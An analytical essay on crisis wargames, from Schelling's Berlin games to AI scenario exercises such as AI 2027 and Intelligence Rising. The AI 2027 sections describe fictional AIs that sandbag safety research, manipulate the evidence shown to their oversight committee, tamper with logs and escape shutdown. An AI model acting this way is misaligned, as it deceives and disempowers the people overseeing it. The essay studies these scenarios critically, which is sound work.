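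So some of the officials around the ExComm had probably practised this sort of decision, but there is no firm evidence that any regular member had. The missile crisis's influence on later games is better documented. In the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play*, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider describes the Sigma games, which American officials played about Vietnam in a format older than the ExComm. Players in 1964 often referred to what they had learned from the missile crisis.

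### The Day After method

In the early 1990s Roger Molander, a former National Security Council staff member, and colleagues at RAND developed the "Day After" exercises to study the spread of nuclear weapons. By 1995 they were also using them to study attacks on computer networks. Players acting as government advisers faced a crisis a few years in the future, moved to the day after it had become much worse, and then returned to the present to discuss how the government should prepare. The last step is the main purpose of the method, because people who have just failed to manage a disaster tend to have strong views about what they needed beforehand.

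All the players were on the American side, and the designers had written the enemy's moves in advance. This made the exercise quick and easy to repeat, but it removed the contest between two teams, which mattered most to Schelling.

Smith and colleagues drew on this method for their AI exercises and cite a 2003 RAND book on defence analysis for details of the method. Their single group of American officials resembles the ExComm much more than Schelling's two teams did, probably because the ExComm and the Principals Committee are both part of the National Security Council.

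### Levine against Schelling

In 1964 three RAND analysts argued about crisis games in drafts they circulated by internal mail. Robert Levine thought the issues were still relevant in 1991 and republished the whole exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991), according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post on the dispute. All three were insiders. Levine had played in some of the games that *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) compared with real crises, and William Jones had helped to run the series.

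Levine's main complaint was that players mistake vivid crises for probable ones. A designer picks one plausible crisis out of thousands, the players spend three days on it, and afterwards it feels more likely than all the crises they did not play. He also distrusted the games' "ersatz history" (an invented future) and "ersatz people" (analysts standing in for presidents). He expected readers to treat any result that sounded like a policy conclusion as confirmed.

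The players' accounts suggest that he was right about vividness. Emery reports that 50 of 77 participants in MIT's games described their emotional involvement as extreme or intense, and that Bloomfield compared leaving a game to waking from a vivid dream. The designers of the Berlin game had seen the danger too. They warned in their plan, which Nitze attached to his memorandum, that such a game could not predict outcomes or test policies, because it contained too many arbitrary elements and a single experience could not prove much. Yet in 1988 Ferguson, one of those designers, told the Harvard seminar that deterrence had seemed to work very well in the Berlin game, and offered this as evidence that deterrence had kept the peace. A busy official reading a two-page summary would have been even more likely to treat a game as evidence.

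On ersatz history, Jones replied modestly that designers could start from that day's newspapers and add only the next few years' equipment. He said there were worse ways to plan, such as refighting the last war. This is fair, but starting from the news makes a scenario less silly without making it probable.

Schelling argued that games can raise possibilities that an analyst working alone would never think of. He used the word "game" only for exercises with at least two separate groups, each ignorant of the other's plans, because only then can one side really misread the other. He compared working alone to drawing a picture with a hidden face, because the person who drew it cannot tell how hard the face is to find without showing it to somebody else. His best-known statement of the argument, from a 1987 essay quoted in *Thomas Schelling* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, is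 that nobody can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him".

That is surely correct, and the Berlin games support it. An analyst writing both sides' parts would have known what every signal meant. In the games, each team worked hard on the signals its actions would send and was confident the other side would understand them, but the other side missed many of them, even though there were Americans on both teams.

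The two arguments are compatible, since Levine attacked claims about what is likely and Schelling defended claims about what is possible. One misread signal proves that officials can misread such a signal, but it is almost no evidence of how often they will. Schelling's defence applies only partly to later exercises that had one team and a prewritten enemy. Such an exercise can still bring out an idea that its designer had missed, but it cannot produce a genuine misunderstanding between opponents.

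Levine's fear that officials would believe games too readily also has a large counterexample in the Sigma games. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, their results were remarkably consistent even though the players and designs changed. The lesson from the 1962 game was that American troops, once in Vietnam, "will be there for some time", but President Johnson still sent combat troops in 1965.

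### The design effect of a dozen seats

A game with twelve players can only end in decisions by twelve people, whoever would decide in a real crisis.

Such a game ends with a dozen people making a choice, whether the real matter would be settled by a handful of officials or by hundreds of firms, courts and agencies. Because that result is certain in either case, the likelihood ratio is one, and the game should not change an observer's opinion about how concentrated the real decision would be.

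Emery quotes a player from an MIT game in which the Americans had used nuclear weapons, who found it disturbing that "a handful of men" could decide the fate of hundreds of millions. He was right because of how the two superpowers controlled their weapons. But the game would have given him the same feeling if he had been wrong, which players can easily forget after an intense weekend.

Designers also have to decide what happens outside the room. Goldhamer's Committee on Nature was an attempt to represent what the seats left out, but when its members announced a riot, they were guessing how a crowd would behave. A control team that reports a market panic is guessing too. The control team also has a timetable to keep. The plan for the Berlin game called for the control team to force the pace so that the exercise would fit into a weekend, and to stop the action from becoming "too diffuse". The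 concern was that the crisis would spread to other regions, but a facilitator who needs a decision by Sunday has much the same reason to keep out a court case or a shareholder revolt.

After Schelling had stopped running the games, other designers tried a two-tier version in which junior players carried out the senior players' decisions. This version might have produced an event like the stray U-2 flight of 27 October 1962, which only the control team could have introduced in the Berlin format. Schelling said the two-tier games never worked, because the senior people did not get seriously involved.

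### What a game can still show

Games are good at finding faults in a plan because a single failure proves that a fault exists. Schelling told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, about a game in which Americans, British, French and Germans tested a new agreement that settled in advance what to do at each stage of a crisis. After two and a half days, the players agreed that its main effect had been to shift their arguments from what to do next to which stage they were in. Even though the game was artificial, this result should trouble anyone who thinks that agreed triggers will remove the need for judgment in a crisis.

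A result is also stronger evidence when it goes against what the game was designed to produce. Schelling's control team fed the players false information to provoke them and still could not start a war. This is better evidence of caution among American officials than a peaceful game without provocation would have been.

The same test applies to the question of who decides. In 1956 the American team at RAND found that its French allies would not keep their commitments, and that the European governments would not spend heavily on defence until someone convinced them that NATO's strategy made sense. This small group learned during play that its decision had less influence than it wanted, and it could learn this only because the designers had given Western Europe its own team.

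Running a game many times deals with some of Levine's objections. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, designed a RAND game so that researchers could record it, change one important variable and run it again. The International Crisis Wargame, which Schneider and colleagues developed in 2018, takes this much further, with 580 players in small teams. All the teams face the same crisis, but some learn that their nuclear command system has a weakness that hackers could exploit, and some learn that they can exploit one in the enemy's. The designers can then compare teams to see what difference the information made. Knowing of a weakness in their own system did not push teams into using nuclear weapons early. Being able to exploit one in the enemy's system was more dangerous, because it encouraged attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

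Running a game with a hundred or so teams instead of one lets a researcher separate the effect of the information from the effect of the personalities in the room. But if every team is a cabinet of five, a hundred teams are no better than one at showing whether a cabinet would be in charge. To measure how much the arrangement changes the outcome, a researcher could give some sessions a single committee and others several companies, a regulator and a court, all able to act on their own. To find out which arrangement a real crisis will have, the researcher would still have to look at who holds the legal powers, the money and the machines.

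## AI 2027 and the tabletop exercise behind it

*AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with four co-authors. Its senior readers have included Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, and could reward honesty only where someone was able to check the answer.

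### The leaked memo

The warning signs come from tests that OpenBrain runs with an older model, Agent-3. Agent-4 does better on some safety research tasks after the testers add random noise to its workings. Noise should make a system perform worse, so the result suggests that Agent-4 has been doing this work badly on purpose. Probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, also often detect activity related to deception and AI takeover, sometimes in copies whose work has nothing to do with either. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and each finding could have an innocent explanation.

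Safety researchers set out their worries in an internal memo and ask the company to shelve Agent-4 while they investigate. They want to bring back Agent-3 and use it to design a successor that people could understand, even if it was less capable. The managers are interested but hesitate, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to *The New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House fears a rogue AI, mass job losses and a private company with too much power. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, which adds several government employees to the company's leadership. Officials also consider replacing the chief executive, but drop the idea when the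 company's staff protest.

The managers had known the memo's contents in September and carried on, so the question reached a committee in good part because someone leaked the memo, a newspaper reported on it and Congress was angry.

The researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. They also cite experiments on models that the team had deliberately made misaligned. Those models stayed misaligned through further training, and the usual tests could not reliably detect it, so a clean test result for Agent-4 would prove very little.

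Their opponents, including researchers as well as executives, reply that none of this shows that Agent-4 itself is misaligned. They add that even if it is, Agent-3 is monitoring it in a secure data centre, so it surely can't do much harm. They also argue that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and closer monitoring as a compromise.

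The compromise is probably the weakest of the three positions. If the experimental results are right, more safety training may leave Agent-4's goals unchanged and make the problem harder to detect. The extra monitoring would also rely heavily on systems less capable than Agent-4. But a divided committee finds this sort of proposal easy to accept.

### Two votes with the same margin

At this point the story splits into two endings, each following a 6–4 committee vote that two members could reverse by changing sides. In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, it votes to slow down and reassess, and humanity survives and becomes extremely rich, although a tiny circle of people controls the AIs.

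*AI 2027* attributes the vote to slow down to immense public pressure and the members' fears of misalignment. Most of that pressure and fear was there before the story split, so it can't explain why the same committee votes to continue in the race ending. The race ending gives no separate reason for that vote and only describes leaders who convince themselves too easily that a few quick fixes have dealt with the danger.

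The order in which the endings were written explains the votes better than anything in the plot. The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation, then went back to the same point and wrote a more hopeful one. The matching margins mark where the two endings split, but they don't imply that a real vote would be close or that the odds of survival are about even. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a review in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's series of personal opinions, complains that people covering the story buried its main claim. The reviewer takes that claim to be a strong chance that all humans will be effectively dead within six years.

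The vote to slow down also has less immediate effect than its place in the plot suggests. Supporters of racing are still powerful, so OpenBrain does not shut Agent-4 down at once. It locks the shared memory that the copies used to communicate, so they have to message each other in English, which staff can check. It also brings in several dozen outside experts, which gives it five times as much expertise as before. The experts question copies of Agent-4 separately, and the copies contradict one another. The company has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down only after this questioning.

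The committee voted 6–4 for an investigation, and the investigation determined the outcome. If the copies had kept their accounts consistent, the same vote might have led to a short delay before the race resumed.

### Making one committee enough

Ten people can decide this much only because the scenario has already sidelined most of the others who might matter. OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In July 2027, the trailing American companies ask for immediate regulation to slow it down, but the president is already on OpenBrain's side. China has merged its best researchers into one group led by DeepCent, which has 10% of the world's AI computing power against OpenBrain's 20%. By October, the race is between OpenBrain and DeepCent.

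The vote to slow down is not enough by itself. OpenBrain spends October training a less capable model while DeepCent rushes ahead. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents power over private industry for national defence, to close the advanced AI projects of the five leading American competitors. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

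The White House had drafted this plan in August, but the president carries it out only in the slowdown ending, after the vote. The committee has no power to carry it out itself. According to a note in *AI 2027*, the plan is politically and legally possible because the heads of the five companies cooperate. They don't sue, they accept token payments for their computers, and in return they and much of their staff join the merged project. If one or two of them had gone to court, OpenBrain might have had to choose between slowing down and keeping its place in the race. By December it has lost its lead over DeepCent, and its fivefold advantage in computing power lets it recover.

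The closures also change the committee, which now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. Each member can read the logs of every other member's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can get superintelligent help in plotting against the rest. The precaution is sensible because some of the project's leaders are by then fantasising about taking over the world.

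During the 2028 election campaign, the committee has to decide how much candidates may use the most persuasive AI yet built. It gives both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because a member might blow the whistle if it favored one party. The opposition candidate complains that Congress should control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The vice president answers that Congress would be much too slow, which is a good answer only in a fast takeoff.

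The president consults the committee and his advisers on strategy towards China, then decides himself to try to win outright. The committee therefore only advises on that question, as the ExComm did.

### How the committee loses control

In the race ending, the committee keeps its formal powers for a while after it loses actual control. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 is much better than people at internal politics, and it influences which evidence reaches the committee. The members quickly receive reassuring results that look excellent, and they never see results that would make them stop. They are delighted and give Agent-5 more freedom. By the middle of 2028, officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations.

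A committee in this position could have wise members and perfect procedure and still fail, because the AI supplying its evidence may have a stake in its decision. Kennedy's advisers did not have this problem with the photographs of Cuba, although they disagreed about how to respond to them.

People get another chance to pause after the vote. In November 2027 the Chinese leader, who fears both misalignment and losing, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public wants talks. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the country shouldn't stop when it is winning, and the president agrees. AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. Extinction in the race ending therefore follows from at least two human choices, and the president makes the later one without a committee vote.

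### What the authors claim for the story

*AI 2027* acknowledges that much of it is guesswork. It calls the task impossible, comparing it to predicting a third world war, but still worth attempting. Its forecasts up to the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends. After that, AI begins to speed up its own development, and *AI 2027* says the pace could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than in the story. A note added in November 2025 says that 2027 had been the writers' single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

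*AI 2027* favors slowing down at the fork but doesn't endorse much of what follows in either branch. A footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, expresses the hope that the events in the scenario do not happen.

The most important caveat to the committee scene is in another footnote, where the team considers it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming. In that case there would be no memo, no leak and no vote, and the company would carry on as before. So even a reader who accepts the story up to September 2027 has no strong reason to expect the October meeting.

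### Playing it at a table

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the story, also runs an exercise that lets people play out other endings. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the president, another played his chief of staff, and a single player represented the entire AI safety field. A facilitator from the team led 30-minute rounds, each covering a few months, with AI improving at the speed forecast in the story.

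Adler played the AI. He first rolled dice to determine its values, because the team believes that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. The dice gave him a character that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of the good of humanity if it had to choose. He points out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than his.

The dice are a good feature because they keep the designers from deciding beforehand that the AI is dangerous. If the team recorded enough sessions, it could also compare how players acted when the AI was safe and when it was unsafe. Separate seats for governments, companies and the AI let players misread one another, as in Schelling's Berlin games.

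The safety field is harder to represent with a single player. It consists of company employees, academics, campaigners and government testers, who disagree about a great deal, yet one player can change the whole field's position by changing his mind. Playing through a few months in half an hour also leaves almost no time for a lawsuit or a bill in Congress, so a decision spread across many institutions would be hard to simulate.

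One player has compared two sessions with opposite outcomes. In one, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the worried and competent one. The other human players acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

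China's team understood the danger but had little to bargain with. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, and without a deal it could expect to win the race if it accepted some risk of an AI takeover. Even Brazil, an economic partner of China, wouldn't support China's proposal because it was afraid to oppose the Americans. American companies' safety tests also missed the problem, since they looked for blatant misbehaviour that this AI would never have shown. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, although the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China's team little time.

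In both games, one of the great powers had sensible people in charge, and the outcome seems to have depended on whether their decision could affect the country with most of the chips, which the story's two votes don't show. But two games are very little evidence, and they may have differed in more than which country's government was worried.

A reader objected that the game had too few AIs, and expected there to be thousands or millions in reality, with different goals. Someone familiar with the game answered that it had many AIs, but the five biggest groups held something like 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. AIs used by the general public did not change the result. Whether a real crisis would look like this depends mainly on how concentrated computing power turns out to be, and the designers had to make an assumption about that before the game began.

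### Three companies, a month apart

A researcher working with the team wrote the 2026 follow-up, with a lot of help from Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. It changes the original scenario's assumptions so that two American competitors trail OpenBrain by only a month and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down.

Many more institutions affect the outcome in this version. After an AI made by NeuroMorph, one of the competitors, causes four deaths in intensive care, Congress requires AI companies to hand over their most advanced models for national security tests. NeuroMorph more than doubles the share of its computing power used for safety, then merges with the other competitor, Elaris Labs. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the president orders tests in which OpenBrain's and Elaris's models test each other, and puts the Department of Energy in charge.

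The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records. Officials conclude only that it is more likely than not misaligned. Without a committee vote, the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The AI Futures Project presents this as the right decision, but it fails because a stolen copy is already running in China. Agent-4 later spreads much further, and more than a dozen countries refuse the American terms for giving it up.

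Power then becomes concentrated again as a race between three American companies turns into a single national project within weeks. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, and the White House creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Close allies soon get seats with limited votes, which they can use on a few high-stakes questions, such as anything that might give the United States a decisive military advantage.

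The ending resembles the 2025 slowdown ending, in which AIs negotiate a settlement and design a new AI to enforce it. The author had tried two other endings and found problems with both, and doesn't know whether the similarity reflects a real feature of the world or a lack of imagination. The similarity is weak evidence that competition between companies must end in central control, because the author took the enforcing AI directly from the earlier story.

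### The July 2026 plan

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a story about what the team thinks governments should do in a world where superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and did some of the writing for the new plan, describes the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They then track down existing chips and move them to data centres that each side's inspectors can visit. The team estimates that this would cover 98.5% of existing chips. A government that cheated with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to build anything decisive,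 so the plan tries to finish within a decade or two.

Existing companies keep training and selling AI in those data centres, under a capability limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use it to work on safety. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the plan's principles, which include publishing the research done at the most advanced training centres and letting several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability. Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose everything except a model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy.

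The plan removes most of the pressures that made the October vote so desperate. No rival is working in secret two months behind, outsiders can check the evidence, and a company that finds a problem can stop to investigate without losing the race.

| | Main rivals | Who makes the main choice | How the choice binds others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending, 2025 | One Chinese company, two months behind | Committee, 6–4 to continue | No need to bind them | Extinction in 2030 |
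| Slowdown ending, 2025 | One Chinese company, two months behind | Committee, 6–4 to slow down | President closes five American projects | Survival, with a tiny group in control |
| Three-company story, 2026 | Two American companies, one month behind | President | Forced sale of computing power, then a treaty | Survival, with AIs taking three-quarters of space |
| Plan A, 2026 | Companies in several countries | American and Chinese governments | Joint control of chips | Superintelligence in 2040, after years of safety work |

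Plan A shares the technology more widely than the power to make decisions about it. Two governments set the limit on capability, and Alexander describes the other countries as something close to non-voting observers. The plan also starts with a wise American president, because the writers decided that America would make only good choices while everyone else behaved realistically. A reader who doubts that America will have such a president has good reason to doubt the rest of the plan, and the Chinese team's defeat in the exercise suggests that a wise leader in Beijing would not be an adequate substitute.

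### Objections and replies

One reader of *AI 2027* asked why Agent-4 would let the committee do anything to it. Both factions presumably use Agent-4 in their work, and it runs the company's cybersecurity. Locking Agent-4's shared memory would take planning, coding and testing, and it is hard to see how staff could do all that undetected.

One of the writers called this the best objection the team had received. He gave three answers in the exchange. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but not good enough at office politics to get its way. The committee might decide out of Agent-4's sight and act before it could respond. And if Agent-4 could manipulate the committee, the result would be much like the race ending, which already shows an AI doing that. He added that none of the players in the team's exercises had tried the strategies the reader had in mind, perhaps because they lacked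 imagination.

The answer about manipulation is a large concession, because if the reader is right, the slowdown ending becomes less likely, and a 6–4 vote to slow down may never happen or may have no effect. In the 2026 story, Agent-4 prepares its escape before the president acts, which is consistent with much of the reader's argument.

Another critic, in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, questions how independent the story is of the industry it describes. A defender had pointed out that Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he disagreed with the company about safety. The critic argues that someone who leaves for that reason probably still shares most of OpenAI's ideas about which safety concerns are legitimate. If the critic is right, the same background might also lead a writer to overrate the importance of what happens in a leading company's meeting rooms. But very few people have been in those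 rooms, so a forecaster who has is worth hearing.

Plan A attracts the opposite complaint, that it underestimates the state. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the American government doesn't simply take over the AI companies in any of Plan A's versions of the future. The companies are unpopular, candidates compete to offer the simplest solution, and the Defense Production Act already exists. The question is fair, since companies are merged under that law in both of the team's earlier stories.

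Critics in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* worry that the two governments might begin with Plan A and then switch to something more authoritarian. A defender of the plan agrees that they could, but says the other proposals carry the same risk. The defender adds that Plan A at least gives advanced AI to more companies in more countries and lets the public see more of what they are doing, and that it would still work reasonably well without its ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. This defence is persuasive against a plan to let one company race ahead, but less so against doing nothing, because a government that knows where nearly every advanced chip is and has inspectors on site would find a takeover much easier than it would today.

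## Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play the governments and technology companies competing to build very advanced AI. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed it, mainly for teaching. In *AI 2027* one committee makes the central choice, whereas Intelligence Rising usually has four teams that make their own choices and can't simply give each other orders.

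### From free role-play to fixed rules

In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), joined a three-person role-play about AI at Oxford. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, but it gave him the idea for the game, which he and others began developing in 2018.

Intelligence Rising had almost no rules at first. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events with between three and 70 participants. Players chose their own roles, from presidents and generals to academics and campaigners, and could try anything plausible. The designers wanted players to be realistic but not timid, so about one action in ten was supposed to have only a 10% chance of happening. The facilitator decided the results of the players' actions. In one game, three players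 took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Its scenario ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment and a basic income that kept most people content. Newspapers in the scenario were reporting that somebody had built AGI, and their sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

These games were too different from one another to compare, and each depended heavily on the facilitator's picture of the world. In September 2019 the designers held a workshop to turn the role-play into a structured game. The version they published had eight roles:

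- United States government: the president and the secretary of defense
- Chinese government: the president and the minister of national defence
- Alphabet, Google's parent company: the chief executive and the head of the AI lab
- Tencent, a Chinese technology company: the chief executive and the head of the AI lab

The pandemic moved the game online in 2020, and in-person games resumed in 2022. Later games kept the teams but were less strict about the number of players, usually with two or three people per team. By March 2025, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, the company teams represented firms such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

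### How a round works

Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. It also has a stock of AI "talent", which in later versions stands for data and computing power as well as researchers. A round represents two years and takes about half an hour:

1. The teams negotiate, in the open or in private.
2. Each team picks two actions, at least one of them public. An action can be almost anything, such as a hiring drive, a new law, a hack or a blockade.
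3. Each team assigns all its talent to basic research or to products and capabilities, and can keep the work secret.
4. The facilitator resolves all the choices together, so no team knows what the others have chosen when it commits itself.
5. The facilitator describes the new state of the world, and the next round begins.

Intelligence Rising uses dice to settle anything uncertain. A five or six on a six-sided die is a success, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slide deck that introduces players to the game. In the 2020 version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent. If one success is enough, a project with one unit succeeds a third of the time and a project with three succeeds about 70% of the time.

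Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. The online version has two branches of four levels each, one for language and one for AI that learns by trial and error. An early language model might unlock a product that adds to a team's budget, or automated propaganda that adds to its soft power. The top level leads to AGI or to "comprehensive AI services", a collection of specialised systems that could do as much as AGI without being a single agent with its own goals. The designers expect that either would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

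A team can win by safely building one of these technologies or by keeping one of its powers three points above the next highest for a full round. Everyone loses if global stability, which starts at seven out of ten, falls to zero, or if any team builds a transformative system without adequate safety measures. Most games end with a dice roll to determine whether the system is safe.

### One committee or four

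A president and a defence chief deciding what to do in the next ten minutes are a very small crisis committee. The game has four such groups, all keeping secrets, so it is closer to Schelling's Berlin games than to the ExComm.

The four groups often turn into two blocs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the players for China and its technology company spend most of their turns at the same table, planning together without being told to. American companies usually side with Washington too, but they deceive it much more often. When the American government partners with them, the companies often keep the final say over deployment, while the government provides military protection. The president uses the Defense Production Act in both of the AI Futures Project's stories about OpenBrain, but players very rarely invoke it, apparently because the companies are too rich and influential by late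 in the game.

Dice rolls mainly represent the institutions that no team plays. If the American players try to nationalise a company, the facilitator may make them roll against opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. They also face an election every two rounds, decided by a roll that is adjusted for things like unemployment and foreign interference. This is better than leaving Congress and the voters out, but a roll can only block or permit what the players have thought of, and a real court or legislature may come up with something else.

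The designers tried including other actors in the early free-form games, but found that those who could neither do advanced AI research nor govern it had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. This is some evidence that only a few actors matter, and it makes the limited seats less arbitrary than they look. However, the facilitator decided what those actors could achieve, and a facilitator who thinks campaigners are weak will let them achieve little. The results therefore partly reflect the designers' own opinion of how much influence these actors have.

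The designers do not name the ExComm as a model. Avin and colleagues place the game in a tradition of military exercises that began in Prussia in the late 18th century, and of later role-plays in business, medicine and politics. The 2025 study does refer to the missile crisis, but its example is Vasili Arkhipov, the officer aboard the submarine B-59, rather than the ExComm. It pairs him with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, to show how much can depend on one person and on luck.

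Real officials have also gamed the AI race. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* recounts a classified planning process that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described to the magazine. Beginning in 2022, officials from at least six departments and offices met in the White House Situation Room, tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves, and played those moves against each other. Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

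### A game from first round to last

Gruetzemacher ran one online game that he and several players later described in detail. Two people played the United States, while China, Tencent and Alphabet had one player each.

China's player had played before, and he spent heavily on secret moves from the first round. Two of his dice rolls failed, but the spending still built a large advantage in cyber power. Alphabet worked on new products and hired more researchers. China then complained publicly that AI was advancing dangerously fast and pressed the Americans to share what they knew.

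The American players wanted cooperation. Over six years of game time, they negotiated the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where most of the talks took place. The United States would stop Alphabet from making AI more capable, China would do the same with Tencent, and everyone would publish their safety research. A naval clash near Taiwan nearly wrecked the talks, but both sides backed down because the agreement required peace.

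The agreement had two gaps. Companies that nobody was playing, such as OpenAI and Sony, hadn't signed it, and the facilitator kept advancing their research. China's player had also reposted the draft in a hurry and left out a line that would have committed China to stop hacking and give up a point of cyber power. The American player signed without noticing the omission.

The turning point came when China was about to win the game through its lead in cyber power. To prevent this, the Americans privately told Alphabet that they would overlook it if the company broke the agreement by researching cyber weapons. Alphabet's player went much further and put his company's talent into AGI research. He reasoned that somebody was going to build AGI, and that his company had the most researchers and had done the most work on safety. He did the research openly because he hadn't understood how secret research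 worked.

One of the American players realised what was happening with about two minutes left in the round. The United States had already used both its actions, so it was too late to send troops into Alphabet. China attacked the company's headquarters and servers, leaving it with one unit of talent. The Americans offered to submit to Chinese leadership, but they had a populist president by then and their dice roll failed. They then backed Alphabet's last attempt at AGI, which also failed, and hit China with nuclear weapons. China's coalition survived with its cyber advantage intact and spent years testing a set of comprehensive AI services, then rolled a ten-sided die to determine whether the system was safe. It was, and China used it to establish communist rule worldwide.

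A single player broke the agreement after a private deal with a government that had expected something milder. Every other team changed its plans immediately, but Alphabet never got its AGI. The outcome depended on the choices of at least three teams and on several dice rolls.

The Americans broke their own agreement largely because of the game's rules, under which a three-point lead in cyber power, held for one round, would have ended the game. A real country that fell behind in cyber power would still exist the next year and could try to catch up. The player who made the side deal later regretted it, having realised that a Chinese victory was better than everybody losing, and wished the game had let all the teams win together.

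### What recurred in 43 games

The facilitators' study covers 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. It is based on the memories of three people who helped design the game: Avin, who ran 20 of the games; James Fox, who ran 19; and Ross Gruetzemacher, who ran 15. They sometimes ran games together, so these figures add up to more than 43.

After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form recording the story and rating the presence of 11 themes, such as espionage and military threats. The three facilitators completed it for 17 games. Alexander Saeri, the only author who was not a facilitator, gave each of them their own forms to reread. Each then wrote separate answers to three questions, about lessons for policymakers, recurring behaviour and changes in their own views. Saeri led a session in which they put the answers on virtual sticky notes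 and sorted them into groups together. The results are organised impressions, and most of the frequencies are phrases such as "quite a few".

| What happened | How often, according to the facilitators |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when research was public | Almost always |
| At least one team championed AI safety | Almost every game |
| States raced through companies that they backed | Most games |
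| States raced directly, usually after nationalising companies | A large minority |
| China acted against Taiwan mainly over chips | About a third of the most recent games |
| The team in second place attacked to stop the leader | Quite a few games |
| Somebody used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or build AI jointly | A few games, usually with at least one defection |
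| A team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

The companies spend a good deal of time telling governments how important safety is, but put most of their own research into getting ahead. As they approach the top of the technology tree, they rush to do the missing safety work or try to get governments to pay for it.

The last row is the most relevant to the crisis committee. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly asked the team about to deploy whether it wanted to wait. This closely resembles the scene in *AI 2027*, with two or three people instead of ten. No team ever chose to wait, although many players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety. In the online game, China did spend years testing, but by then it had no serious rival, so it lost little by waiting.

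This does not show that real committees will never stop, because a team that waits in the final round gives up its best chance of winning, and the players don't have to live with the consequences. The same players sometimes agreed to pause earlier in the game, before anyone had reached AGI, and the facilitators say this often led to better endings. Good outcomes nearly always needed coordination between rivals, preferably with trust built up over years and a way to check compliance. Deals that teams rushed to draft near the end usually failed. If the games are any guide, most of the useful decisions come before a small group is asked whether to deploy.

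Having several teams also makes the ending riskier, because each one that reaches the top level rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to spoil the outcome for everyone. If three teams each had an 80% chance of building a safe system, and the rolls were independent, the chance that all three systems would be safe would be about 51%. A committee that stopped one of the teams would raise that chance only to 64%.

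### Who played and who judged

The facilitators openly acknowledge their own influence. They designed and ran the game, studied it and wrote the paper, and they recruited new facilitators through their professional networks. They also compared notes for years, so their three sets of impressions are not independent.

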